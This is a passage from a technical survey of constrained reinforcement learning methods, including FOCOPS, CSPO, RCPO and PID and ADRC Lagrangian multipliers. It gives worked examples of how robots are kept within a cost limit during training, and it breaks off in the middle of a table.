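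Here $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, $\nu$ is a Lagrange multiplier for cost, and $\kappa$ controls how far the policy shifts towards better actions. Suppose a robot is equally likely to take a fast path, with a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2, or a careful path, with advantages of −1 and −2. With $\kappa = 1.5$, the formula gives the fast path a probability of 79% if $\nu = 0$, 66% if $\nu = 0.25$ and 21% if $\nu = 1$.

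The network usually cannot represent $\pi^*$ exactly, so FOCOPS trains it by gradient descent to reduce its KL divergence from $\pi^*$. This "projects" $\pi^*$ onto the policies that the network can represent, whereas PCPO projects onto those that meet the cost limit. During training, FOCOPS skips recorded states where the policy has already moved by more than $\delta$ and ends the update when the average change exceeds $\delta$.

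Finding the exact $\kappa$ and $\nu$ would take too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues fix $\kappa$ and adjust $\nu$ after each batch, raising it if the measured cost is over the limit and lowering it otherwise. CPO's error bound applies to $\pi^*$ with the exact values, but not to the network that FOCOPS trains. Adjusting $\nu$ lets FOCOPS start from an infeasible policy, even though the theory assumes a feasible one. In two of their tasks, the policy started over the limit, and raising $\nu$ brought it back within the limit.

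CUP keeps PCPO's order but changes both steps. Yang and colleagues, a different team from PCPO's, replace the trust region in the first step with a penalty on the square root of the KL divergence. The second step minimises the distance to the improved policy, subject to

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \text{estimated change in cost} + \beta_k\sqrt{\bar{D}_{KL}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi)} \le d$$

The term with $\beta_k$ reserves part of the budget for the surrogate's error. CUP projects by gradient descent on the distance plus a learned multiplier times the excess cost. This avoids linearising the constraint, but a small number of gradient steps may not bring the cost down to the limit, whereas PCPO's formula meets the linearised limit in one step.

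CUP's guarantee can't be right, because it multiplies the permitted excess by $\beta_k$, which would make the excess vanish as $\beta_k$ approaches zero. A smaller $\beta_k$ shrinks the reserve but doesn't remove the surrogate's error. In the earlier alley example, the surrogate gave a cost of 3 for a policy whose true cost was 4. With a limit of 3 and no reserve, the projection would accept this policy.

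### CSPO: a correction that depends on steepness

Belouadah and colleagues start from the shortest parameter step back to the linearised limit, which is also the basis of PCPO's $L^2$ projection. For a policy over the limit by $v$, the step is $-vb/\|b\|^2$. Their algorithm, CSPO, does not take this step directly. It adds a penalty to the training objective whose gradient points the same way, which is equivalent to raising the multiplier from $\nu$ to

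$$\nu_{\text{eff}} = \nu + \frac{\alpha v}{\|b\|^2}$$

The factor $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the excess to correct. With $b = (1, 0)$, $v = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, the multiplier and the pull on the first parameter both rise by 0.09. If the cost is ten times as steep, with $b = (10, 0)$, the pull rises by only 0.009, because a step a tenth as long would remove the same excess. By contrast, an ordinary multiplier's pull is ten times as strong where the cost is ten times as steep, which makes overshooting more likely.

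The extra term disappears once the surrogate cost is within the limit, so CSPO has the same candidate optima as the original constrained problem. PCPO with $L^2$ projection lacks this property. CSPO also weighs reward against cost in each gradient step, so it may take several updates to get back to the limit. Belouadah and colleagues prove that a small enough step reduces the surrogate cost if the violation exceeds a threshold proportional to $1/\alpha$. A step may also reduce smaller violations, but this is not guaranteed.

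In Belouadah and colleagues' point-mass navigation task, CSPO took an average of 3.1 rounds of training to return to the limit after a violation, compared with 7.1 for a standard learned multiplier. But APPO, which uses a quadratic penalty without the adjustment for steepness, recovered faster on three of the nine tasks. The adjustment also depends on an accurate cost gradient, and Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient estimate may be too noisy when costs are rare.

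*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) projects the gradients before updating the policy. It combines the projected reward and risk gradients into one direction that raises the return and lowers the risk, with a step size set by a bound on curvature. The two gradients must not lie along the same line. If the risk measure is expected cost, this condition fails at a constrained optimum on the cost limit, where any small change that raises the reward also raises the cost.

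## Reward Constrained Policy Optimization: a penalty weight that is learned

CPO and PCPO recalculate the trade-off between reward and cost at every update. Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), by Tessler and colleagues, instead keeps one weight on cost throughout training and adjusts it slowly. The weight rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. Between adjustments, the robot has a single reward to maximize, so most reinforcement learning algorithms can train it.

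### The Lagrangian and the price of cost

The weight comes from a standard tool of constrained optimisation. The Lagrangian of a CMDP combines the expected return and the expected cost return in one score:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_C(\pi) - d\right), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a price. A policy loses $\lambda$ for each unit of expected cost above the limit and gains $\lambda$ for each unit below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "a learned price of constraint violation". The task is then to solve

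$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_{\pi} \; L(\pi, \lambda)$$

A feasible policy's score is its return plus a bonus for any slack in the constraint. For any penalty weight $\lambda$, the highest score over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the return of any feasible policy. Minimizing this highest score over $\lambda$ gives the tightest of these bounds.

In the earlier example, a robot with a budget of 25 contacts can take a hazardous route (20 goals, 60 contacts) or a detour (12 goals, 10 contacts). The hazardous route scores $20 - 35\lambda$ and the detour scores $12 + 15\lambda$. The bound is the higher of the two scores, so it is 20 at $\lambda = 0$ and 16.5 at $\lambda = 0.3$. It is lowest at $\lambda = 0.16$, where both routes score 14.4. The best feasible mixture of the two routes also achieves 14.4 goals on average.

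*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proved that the tightest bound equals the best feasible return in general, even though the problem is not convex. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) explain in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* that the result needs bounded rewards and at least one policy strictly inside the limit. They also bound the gap between the two quantities for neural networks, which cannot represent every policy. If a network can match any policy to within $\epsilon$, the gap is at most $(B + \lambda)\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $B$ is the largest reward and $\lambda$ is the best multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. With $B = \lambda = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the gap is at most 2 out of a possible return of 100.

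To find the right price, RCPO measures the cost of the current policy and moves the multiplier in proportion to the excess:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\right)$$

The table shows the two-route robot with a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.003, assuming that the robot learns the best route for each penalty weight before the weight changes again.

| Update | Multiplier | Best route | Contacts | Change in multiplier |
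|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Hazardous | 60 | +0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | Hazardous | 60 | +0.105 |
| 3 | 0.210 | Detour | 10 | −0.045 |
| 4 | 0.165 | Detour | 10 | −0.045 |
| 5 | 0.120 | Hazardous | 60 | +0.105 |
| 6 | 0.225 | Detour | 10 | −0.045 |

From update 3 on, the multiplier repeats a cycle of ten values, three of which lead to the hazardous route. Over a full cycle the robot averages 25 contacts and 14.4 goals, which is optimal. But no single policy in the cycle is optimal, because each one is either 35 contacts over the limit or 15 under it.

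Tessler and colleagues describe RCPO as unaffected by the scale of the reward, which is true of its end point but not of how quickly it gets there. If each goal were worth 10 points instead of 1, the right value for the multiplier would be 1.6, and the multiplier would take 16 updates to pass it instead of 2.

### Three learning speeds

RCPO trains three things at once. The fastest is the critic, a network that predicts values. It learns from the penalised reward

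$$\hat{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda c(s,a)$$

and after each step it moves its prediction for the current state towards $\hat{r}$ plus the discounted prediction for the next state. The policy learns more slowly and uses the critic's predictions to tell good actions from bad ones. The multiplier is the slowest.

The order matters because each part is updated as if the slower ones were fixed. Suppose a state has an expected reward of 100 and an expected cost of 20. Its penalised value is 90 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 88 at $\lambda = 0.6$, so the critic's predictions go out of date whenever the multiplier changes. The multiplier should respond to the cost of a policy that has had time to adapt to its current value. If the multiplier changes faster than the policy can adapt, the multiplier overshoots. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) set out to fix this problem in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement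 Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*.

The convergence theory requires learning rates that shrink over time. The policy's and the multiplier's rates must each sum to infinity so that learning never stalls, while their squares must have a finite sum so that noise averages out. The ratio of the multiplier's rate to the policy's must also approach zero. For example, rates of $k^{-0.6}$ for the policy and $1/k$ for the multiplier at update $k$ meet these conditions.

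This scheme predates RCPO. Panda and Bhatnagar (2023), who analysed how quickly such algorithms converge, trace it to a 2005 algorithm by Vivek Borkar that stored values in a table, and to versions from 2010 and 2012 that approximated those values. With RCPO, Tessler and colleagues extended the scheme to a wider range of constraints.

### A substitute penalty for the critic

A critic can learn a discounted sum because the value of a state is the immediate cost plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state. Many useful limits lack this recursive form. For example, whether a robot meets a limit on its average torque over an episode depends on the episode's length and the torque the robot has already used.

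RCPO therefore uses two measures of cost. The critic and the policy learn from the discounted sum of the per-step penalties, which Tessler and colleagues call a guiding penalty. The multiplier responds to the real constraint, which RCPO measures over complete episodes. If the guiding penalty understates the real cost, the real cost stays over the limit and the multiplier keeps rising, which compensates.

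This arrangement also allows limits on probabilities. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the expected total cost is the probability of crashing, so a limit of 0.01 allows an average of one crash in 100 episodes. Where an unsafe event does not end the episode, Paternain and colleagues limit the expected number of unsafe steps, which is at least as large as the probability that one occurs.

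The discounted cost is a valid substitute only if lowering it also lowers the real cost far enough. Suppose a robot chooses once between two corridors. The first costs 1 unit immediately and nothing later. The second earns more reward and costs nothing for 500 steps, then 1 unit per step for 100 steps. The total costs are 1 and 100, so with a limit of 50 only the first corridor is feasible. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted costs are 1 and 0.42. The second corridor then has both the higher reward and the lower penalty, and raising the multiplier increases its advantage.

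### What the theorem guarantees

The convergence theorem excludes such cases by assuming that every local minimum of the guiding penalty satisfies the real constraint. A local minimum here is a policy whose penalty cannot be reduced by any small change. Under this assumption, RCPO converges with probability 1 to a fixed point at which the policy is feasible. The argument is that training cannot settle on an infeasible policy, because the multiplier would still be rising. As it rises, the penalty outweighs the reward, and the policy ends up at a local minimum of the penalty, which is feasible by assumption.

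Tessler and colleagues use the torque limit to defend the assumption. A robot that applies no torque satisfies the limit, so the assumption holds if gradient descent can reach that policy from any starting point. Many tasks have a similar do-nothing policy, but that is not enough, because the assumption requires every local minimum of the cost to be feasible. A robot might settle into a path with 30 contacts where any small change adds more, while a completely different path has only 5. With a limit of 25, the multiplier would grow without bound, or to the designer's cap, and the robot would stay on the first path. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that without the assumption the final policy may be infeasible, and that the constraint then only discourages cost.

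The assumption is hardest to meet when the limit is zero, because every local minimum must then have zero cost. Wagner and colleagues note that, with this limit, methods that use a multiplier often produce policies that are either unsafe or too cautious to complete the task.

The theorem also needs a condition that Tessler and colleagues do not list. The standard theory they cite requires the policy that training converges to to change smoothly with the multiplier. In the two-route problem, that policy jumps from one route to the other when the multiplier crosses 0.16. Smaller learning rates would bring the multiplier closer to 0.16, but the robot would still switch routes each time the multiplier crossed that value.

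Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same behaviour in a small monitoring task. An agent had to spend at least one third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another place. They trained it for 400,000 short runs with a primal-dual method, the family RCPO belongs to. The agent met both requirements on average over training, but only by switching between policies that did not individually meet both, so they could not stop training at an arbitrary point and keep the resulting policy. To fix this, they give the policy the multiplier as an extra input and keep updating the multiplier after training.

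Even when RCPO converges, the theorem guarantees only a feasible policy, which may still perform poorly. For example, a robot may satisfy the constraint by standing still. The theorem also places no limit on cost before convergence. In the robot experiments the multiplier started at zero, so training did not penalize cost at first. Tessler and colleagues suggest combining RCPO with CPO to keep policies feasible during training, but they did not try it.

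Later work gives convergence rates. Panda and Bhatnagar analyze long-run average costs with a linear critic and a capped multiplier. They prove that the number of samples needed to bring the squared gradient of the Lagrangian below $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $\epsilon^{-2.5}$, so making $\epsilon$ ten times smaller takes about 316 times as many samples. A small gradient with respect to the policy does not guarantee that the cost is within the limit. *CRPO* (2020) has a stronger result for an algorithm without a multiplier, which improves the reward when the estimated cost is acceptable and reduces the cost otherwise. After $T$ updates, both its remaining violation and its distance from the best feasible return are of order $1/\sqrt{T}$.

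### The Mars rover

Tessler and colleagues first tested RCPO on a grid in which a rover drives from the top left corner to the top right. Each step reduces the reward by 0.01, hitting a rock ends the episode, and 5% of moves go in a random direction. Shorter paths pass more rocks. The rover learned a safer path when the limit on the probability of crashing was 1% than when it was 50%.

Reward Constrained Policy Optimization compares its method, RCPO, with a version that optimised the same Lagrangian from complete episodes, without the discounted penalty. RCPO learned faster and its results varied less under both limits. This supports using a critic, but the experiment does not compare learned penalty weights with fixed ones, because both versions learned theirs.

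The 1% limit is also hard to check. Each evaluation ran 1,024 episodes, so a rover exactly at the limit would crash about 10 times, with a standard error of about 3. The multiplier changed slowly. At a learning rate of 0.000025, it would take about 84,000 updates to rise from 0.6 to 1 if the rover crashed in 20% of episodes. Tessler and colleagues started it at 0.6 to shorten the rise, so they still chose part of the penalty by hand.

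*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) repeated the rover task with the same safety limit. RCPO and the paper's algorithm, APPROPO, reached similar rewards after about 8,000 samples.

### Six robots with a torque limit

The main experiment used six simulated robots that learn to move forward. Tessler and colleagues limited average torque to 25% to prolong the life of the motors. They trained each robot for a million time steps with PPO, an algorithm that clips each update to keep the policy close to the previous one. They compared the learned weight with fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table shows final torque and reward, including the results for the fixed weight that earned the most reward while meeting the limit.

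| Robot | No penalty | Best fixed weight within the limit | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, reward 94 | 2.4%, reward 12 | 24%, reward 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, reward 3,364 | 24.6%, reward 3,364 (weight 0) | 25.2%, reward 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, reward 2,611 | 15.7%, reward 866 | 26%, reward 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, reward 617 | none | 24.3%, reward 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, reward 2,990 | 13.9%, reward −0.4 | 26.7%, reward 1,547 |
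| Ant | 36.7%, reward 1,313 | 16.6%, reward 1,012 | 15.2%, reward 1,032 |

Tessler and colleagues conclude that RCPO found a feasible or nearly feasible policy for every robot. With the same starting multiplier and learning rate throughout, it brought five of the six robots to within two percentage points of the limit, which no fixed weight in the test did. For the swimmer and the humanoid, it met the limit and lost much less reward than any fixed weight that also met it, if any did. But three of its six results are slightly over the limit, and Tessler and colleagues state in their caption that only results at or below the limit are valid.

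RCPO failed most clearly on Walker2d. The robot met the limit without any penalty, so the right multiplier was zero, yet RCPO lost 82% of the reward and ended just over the limit. This may be because high torque early in training raised the multiplier, which then fell too slowly. The ant may have had the same problem. At a true solution, the multiplier is positive only if the cost is exactly at the limit, but the ant finished almost ten points under the limit with less reward than the unpenalised ant.

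The comparison with fixed weights is weak because it skips every weight between 0.00001 and 0.1, a 10,000-fold range. HalfCheetah used 40.8% torque at the lower weight and hardly moved at the higher one, so a weight in between might have matched RCPO. CPO's test of fixed penalties also left a gap, but a much narrower one.

The table also doesn't report the number of training runs or include error bars, and some of its figures suggest large random variation. Adding the smallest penalty raised the swimmer's torque from 30.4% to 37.4%, and the humanoid used more torque with a penalty weight of 100 than with no penalty. If chance can shift torque by several points, it could account for both RCPO's small violations and its small margins under the limit.

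The settings did not follow the theory either. The multiplier's learning rate was multiplied by $1 - 10^{-9}$ at each update, so it fell by only 0.1% over a million updates and was practically constant. The critic's listed learning rate was half the policy's, although the critic is supposed to learn fastest.

ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* repeated the HalfCheetah task and also trained a robot that walked within the torque limit. It needed much larger weights than the original experiment, where 0.1 was enough to stop the robot; in the replication, torque was still 39% at a weight of 1. A difference in how the two programs scaled rewards seems a more likely reason than the post's suggestion that PPO's clipping weakened the penalty, because Tessler and colleagues also used PPO. The multiplier's learning rate had to be higher than the policy's, contrary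 to the theory, and training still worked. The replication is limited evidence because the multiplier update printed in the post subtracts a variable named after the multiplier, where the formula subtracts the torque limit.

### Fixed and learned weights in later experiments

A much larger study tested values between the earlier fixed weights. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained robots on eight simulated tasks with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, using ten training runs for each. For each of two cost limits per task, they then compared the best fixed weight with a multiplier that followed RCPO's update rule.

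The learned multiplier kept the average cost within the limit in 12 of the 16 cases, and in the other four it exceeded a limit of 25 by less than 3. The fixed weight stayed within the limit in only 9 cases, even though finding it took 250 training runs per task. Some of its misses were large, such as a cost of 506 against a limit of 400 for the ant. Spoor and colleagues attribute some deviations to having chosen the weights from smoothed curves. The fixed weight sometimes gave a higher return. In a task where a robot circles inside a boundary, with a limit of 25, its return was 45.2 at a cost of 4.8, compared with a return of 41.8 at a cost of 19.9 for the learned multiplier.

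The best weight varied widely with the task and the limit. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar spread across weights from 0.3 to 1,000. The largest weight that kept the return above 75% of its unpenalised level was 1 in a task called DarkRoom, 10 for HalfCheetah and 30 for the ant. Using the ant's weight in DarkRoom would therefore reduce the return by more than a quarter.

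With a learned multiplier, the designer no longer has to do this search but must choose the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of the widely used OmniSafe software library, warns that large values of either can reduce the reward and small ones can lead to constraint violations. *LOCU* (2026) also reports that training can be sensitive to the starting value and to how fast the multiplier changes relative to the policy.

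## Why the penalty weight oscillates and how it is steadied

RCPO's multiplier is a running total of how far past policies were over or under the limit, so it keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit. By then the multiplier is too high, and the policy becomes overcautious. The multiplier falls while the cost stays under the limit, and the cost then climbs past the limit again.

### The cycle in numbers

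Suppose a robot is limited to 25 contacts per episode. Its contacts per episode rise by 10 at each update when the multiplier is 0 and fall by 10 when it is 2. The change is linear in between, so a multiplier of 1 holds them steady. The multiplier rises by 0.1 for each contact over the limit and falls by 0.1 for each contact under it.

| Update | Cost | Multiplier | Cost with proportional term | Multiplier with proportional term |
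|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 | 35 | 1 | 35 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 35 | 2 | 30 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 25 | 2 | 22.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 15 | 1 | 21.3 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 15 | 0 | 24.4 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 25 | 0 | 26.6 | 1.05 |

At update 4 the cost is back at 25, but the multiplier is twice as large as needed, so the cost drops to 15. The cycle repeats every six updates and never dies out. The last two columns show the same robot with a correction that Stooke and colleagues introduced after they saw oscillations or overshoot in most of the simulated robot tasks in Safety Gym.

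### Integral, proportional and derivative control

Control engineers call a correction that accumulates past errors integral control. To see why it oscillates, let $x$ be the policy's parameters, $f$ the negative of the return and $g = J_C - d$ the excess cost. With dots for rates of change during training, the policy and multiplier follow

$$\dot{x} = -\nabla f - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \dot{\lambda} = \alpha g$$

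Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot{x} + A\dot{x} + \alpha g \nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g$$

A mass on a spring obeys the same kind of equation. The last term pulls the policy towards the limit, and $A$ acts as friction. Platt and Barr proved in 1988 that this system settles at the limit if $A$ is positive definite, but there is no such guarantee for a neural network. In the robot example, reward and cost are linear, so $A$ is zero and the oscillations do not die out.

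Stooke and colleagues add friction by making the multiplier respond to the rate of change of the excess, $\dot{\lambda} = \alpha g + \beta \dot{g}$. Since $\dot{g} = \nabla g^\top \dot{x}$, the friction matrix becomes $A + \beta \nabla g \nabla g^\top$. The added matrix resists only movements that change the cost. Integrated over time, $\beta \dot{g}$ adds a term to the multiplier that is proportional to the current excess. In the table, this proportional term has a weight of 0.05, so the excess of 10 at update 2 immediately adds 0.5 to the multiplier. By update 7, the cost is within 2 of the limit.

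An older method adds a quadratic penalty on the constraint violation, which damps the oscillations in a similar way. But the penalty also adds a curvature term to the friction matrix, and this term can work against the damping.

A derivative term raises the multiplier in proportion to how fast the cost is rising. With a weight of 0.05, a rise from 15 to 20 contacts adds 0.25 to the multiplier, even though the robot is still under its limit. In the spring equation, this term acts like extra mass in the direction that changes the cost, which weakens the existing friction. Stooke and colleagues warn that the term may cause instability.

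The full rule, called PID after its three terms, is

$$I_k = \max(0,\; I_{k-1} + \Delta_k), \qquad \lambda_k = \max\left(0,\; K_P\Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D \max(0,\; \Delta_k - \Delta_{k-1})\right)$$

where $\Delta_k = J_C(\pi_k) - d$. The derivative term ignores falls in cost, so it never slows a return to safety. The integral term remains necessary because the other two vanish when the cost is steady at the limit. With only a proportional term of weight 0.05, the robot would need a permanent excess of 20 contacts to keep its multiplier at 1.

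Letting the multiplier change faster required two other modifications. Stooke and colleagues replace RCPO's single critic, which goes out of date whenever the multiplier changes, with separate critics for reward and cost. They also divide the training objective by $1 + \lambda$ so that a large multiplier does not cause large policy updates.

Another option is to rescale the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, so that a multiplier of 1 gives both equal influence. This makes the controller's settings independent of the units of reward. When Stooke and colleagues multiplied the rewards of one task by 0.1 and by 10, training with this rescaling went almost the same way each time. Without it, the right multiplier changed with the rewards, and the controller's settings no longer suited the task.

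### What PID control achieves

Stooke and colleagues varied the multiplier's learning rate $K_I$ over several orders of magnitude, on a task where a four-legged robot had to reach goals with a cost limit of 50. As the rate increased, the cost swings became shorter and smaller until they disappeared. This trend matches the spring equation, which predicts that quadrupling the rate halves both the period and the height of the swings if there is no friction and the initial error in the multiplier is the same. RCPO's convergence theory assumes a slow multiplier, but a slow multiplier produced the largest swings in this experiment.

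On a button-pressing task, a high learning rate ($K_I = 0.1$) made the multiplier jump between extremes and lowered the robot's long-run return. Adding a proportional term with a weight of 0.25 or 1 kept returns high and, at learning rates below 0.1, reduced the total excess cost during training on all four tasks in this comparison. Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot in the button task. Stooke and colleagues tuned the controllers by hand and show the effects only as curves, without giving a percentage reduction in violations.

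Later comparisons are less favourable to PID. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and a plain multiplier, even after considerable tuning. On a task where a simulated car drives to goals, the average cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but one episode in a hundred had a cost above 83 with PID and above 64 without. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also states that PID often fails to beat a plain multiplier in practice.

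In experiments by Spoor and colleagues, a controller with proportional and integral terms kept the average cost within the limit in 9 of 16 cases, while the plain rule did so in 12. In the controller's worst case, the cost was 27.5 against a limit of 10.

But this controller was very weak. Spoor and colleagues set both gains to 0.0001, whereas Stooke and colleagues, who rescaled gradients the same way, used 0.1 for the proportional gain and 0.001 for the integral gain. With gains of 0.0001, an excess of 17 in all 1,750 batches of a run would raise the multiplier by only about 3. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one setting. They also kept the plain rule's learning rate at 0.035, so the evidence on sensitivity to that rate comes from Stooke and colleagues.

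Spoor and colleagues show how much results vary between training runs. On the circle task with a cost limit of 25, the plain rule's cost averaged 19.9 across ten runs, with a standard deviation of 7.7. If the results follow a bell curve, about a quarter of runs would end over the limit. Spoor and colleagues raise the possibility of training with a stricter limit than the real one.

### Estimating the disturbance

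Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, take their controller from active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which Han introduced in 1998. They treat everything that moves the cost, apart from the multiplier, as one unknown disturbance $f$:

$$\ddot{J}_C = f - \lambda$$

The paper has a plus sign before $\lambda$, which would mean that a higher penalty raises the cost, but its final update rule agrees with the minus sign. An observer, a small running calculation, estimates $f$ by comparing the cost's actual change with the change the multiplier alone would have caused. If a multiplier of 1 changes the rate of increase by only −0.4, the estimate moves towards 0.6, and the controller raises the multiplier to cancel it.

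The second new part is a moving target $r(t)$, which starts at the current cost and tightens smoothly to $d$. For a robot that starts at a steady cost of 65 with a limit of 25 and a tightening speed of 0.1 per update, the target is about 54 after 10 updates and 27 after 50. The controller thus tolerates early violations in order to avoid overshoot later. With $e = J_C - r$ as the distance from the target, the rule is

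$$\lambda = (k_p + \omega k_d)\,e + (k_d + \omega)\,\dot{e} + \omega k_p \int e\,dt - \ddot{r}$$

where $\omega$ sets the observer's speed. If the target is fixed at $d$, this is simply a PID controller whose three gains depend on $k_p$, $k_d$ and $\omega$. What distinguishes ADRC is therefore the moving target and the automatic choice of $\omega$.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, the observer estimates the disturbance more accurately than integral control does if $\omega$ exceeds a certain bound. The program has to estimate this bound from the largest ratio between successive changes in noisy cost measurements. Noise can make a denominator tiny and the ratio huge, so the theorem gives little assurance for real training.

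The table shows the percentage of training in which the policy violated the constraint, averaged over runs. The TD3 algorithm reuses old data.

| Task | Base algorithm | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, push | PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| Car, push | TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| Car, push | TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| Racecar, goal | PPO | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| Racecar, goal | TRPO | 64 | 49 | 34 |
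| Racecar, goal | TD3 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC improved every row, though only slightly in the last. The cut in violations of up to 74% reported in the abstract matches the best gain setting on the racecar task, where the violation rate fell from 79% with PID to 20% with ADRC. When Zhang and colleagues removed the moving target, the rate with PPO on that task rose from 33% to 65%, so much of the benefit comes from the target. Some of the remaining lead over PID may come from better gain settings.

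### A multiplier without memory

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces the running total with a new multiplier computed from each batch of episodes. For a fixed policy with average cost $c$, the multiplier that minimises the Lagrangian is zero if $c$ is below the limit $d$ and the largest value allowed if $c$ is above it. Adding a quadratic term $\lambda^2/(2\beta)$ replaces this jump with the continuous rule $\lambda = \beta\max(0, c-d)$. This is proportional control, so the cost stays above $d$ whenever a positive multiplier is needed to hold it down.

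Structural dual adaptation avoids waiting for a violation by also using the returns $R$ and costs $C$ of individual episodes. It minimises

$$\tau \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{(R - \lambda C)/\tau}\right] + \lambda(d - c) + \frac{\lambda^2}{2\beta}$$

Unless the multiplier is at zero or its cap, the solution satisfies $\lambda = \beta(c + m(\lambda) - d)$, where $m(\lambda)$ is an average cost that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return $R - \lambda C$. With the default $\tau = 1$, an episode whose penalised return is 10 points higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, so $m$ can nearly equal the cost of the one episode in the batch with the highest penalised return. A numerical search finds $\lambda$, so the multiplier needs no learning rate.

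If every episode has the same cost, $m$ equals $c$ and the rule becomes $\lambda = \beta(2c - d)$, so the penalty starts when the cost passes half the limit. With the default $\beta$ of 0.1 and a limit of 25, a robot that needs a multiplier of 1 would settle at a cost of 17.5, but one that needs a multiplier of 5 would settle at 37.5. The method reaches the exact optimum only if $\beta$ matches the right multiplier, a condition Yu and colleagues state in their optimality result. The right multiplier is unknown before training.

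With PPO as the base algorithm and a limit of 25, structural dual adaptation exceeded the limit in 6.7% of training updates on the ant, compared with 38.7% for a plain multiplier. On the two-legged Walker2d, the figures were 13.0% and 41.7%. This comparison did not include PID. The new multiplier changed about ten times as much per update as the plain one, so a steadier multiplier does not explain the improvement. Early penalties alone do not explain it either, because a variant with a fixed threshold at half the limit still exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates on the ant.

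Yu and colleagues compared their method, structural dual adaptation, with PID on HASARD, a set of 18 tasks with camera images. Structural dual adaptation met the cost limit on every task, while PID met nine limits and missed the other nine by 5% or less. PID therefore tracked the limits closely, whereas structural dual adaptation usually stayed well below them, with a cost of 12.8 against a limit of 50 on one task. It still earned more reward than PID on every task where both met the limit.

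### Why the right price exists but the last policy can miss the limit

All these controllers search for a single penalty weight on cost. Such a weight exists because the pairs of expected return and cost that policies can achieve form a convex set. Choosing between two policies at random at the start of each episode gives a weighted average of their expected returns and costs, so every point on the line between their two pairs is achievable. In the linear program for small CMDPs, averaging two valid sets of state-action shares gives another valid set, so a single policy can achieve the same return and cost without the random choice.

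The highest achievable return, plotted against the cost limit, is therefore a curve that never bends upwards. A straight line can touch it at $d$ without crossing it, and the slope of that line is the multiplier. For the robot with a hazardous route and a detour, the curve is a straight line from 12 goals at 10 contacts to 20 goals at 60 contacts, with a slope of 0.16. Paternain and colleagues describe the same equivalence for safety probabilities, where varying the penalty weights traces the same trade-offs as varying the required safety levels.

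A small neural network cannot represent every policy, so its curve of return against cost may have dents that no penalty weight can reach. Spoor and colleagues found a possible example when they plotted this curve for a one-legged robot. It was steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300 and then steep again, which cannot happen on the ideal curve. Imperfect training or averaging across runs could also explain the shape.

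Even with the right price available, the plain update guarantees feasibility only on average. Since $\lambda_{k+1} \ge \lambda_k + \eta(J_C(\pi_k) - d)$ at every update, adding up $T$ updates gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\left(J_C(\pi_k) - d\right) \le \frac{\lambda_{T+1} - \lambda_1}{\eta T}$$

If the multiplier stays bounded, the right side shrinks to zero. In the six-update cycle, the average cost is exactly 25, but two of the six policies have a cost of 35.

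In theory, the designer could store every policy and pick one at random for each episode. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that this takes a lot of memory and that the chosen policy may still violate the constraint badly. Averaging the networks' parameters is no substitute because the averaged network may behave unlike any of the originals.

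Theorems about the last iterate (the final policy) usually rely on an entropy bonus, a small reward for randomness. In the two-route problem, a bonus with weight $\tau$ makes the probability of the hazardous route $1/(1 + e^{-(8 - 50\lambda)/\tau})$. The policy then changes smoothly with the multiplier $\lambda$ instead of jumping at 0.16. At $\tau = 1$ and $\lambda \approx 0.177$, it takes the hazardous route with probability 0.3 and meets the limit exactly.

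Lu and colleagues count how many policy-gradient evaluations their methods need before the final policy is within $\epsilon$ of both the best return and the limit. The last column ignores logarithmic factors.

| Policy class | Method | Evaluations, up to logarithms | Extra work for a tenfold smaller $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
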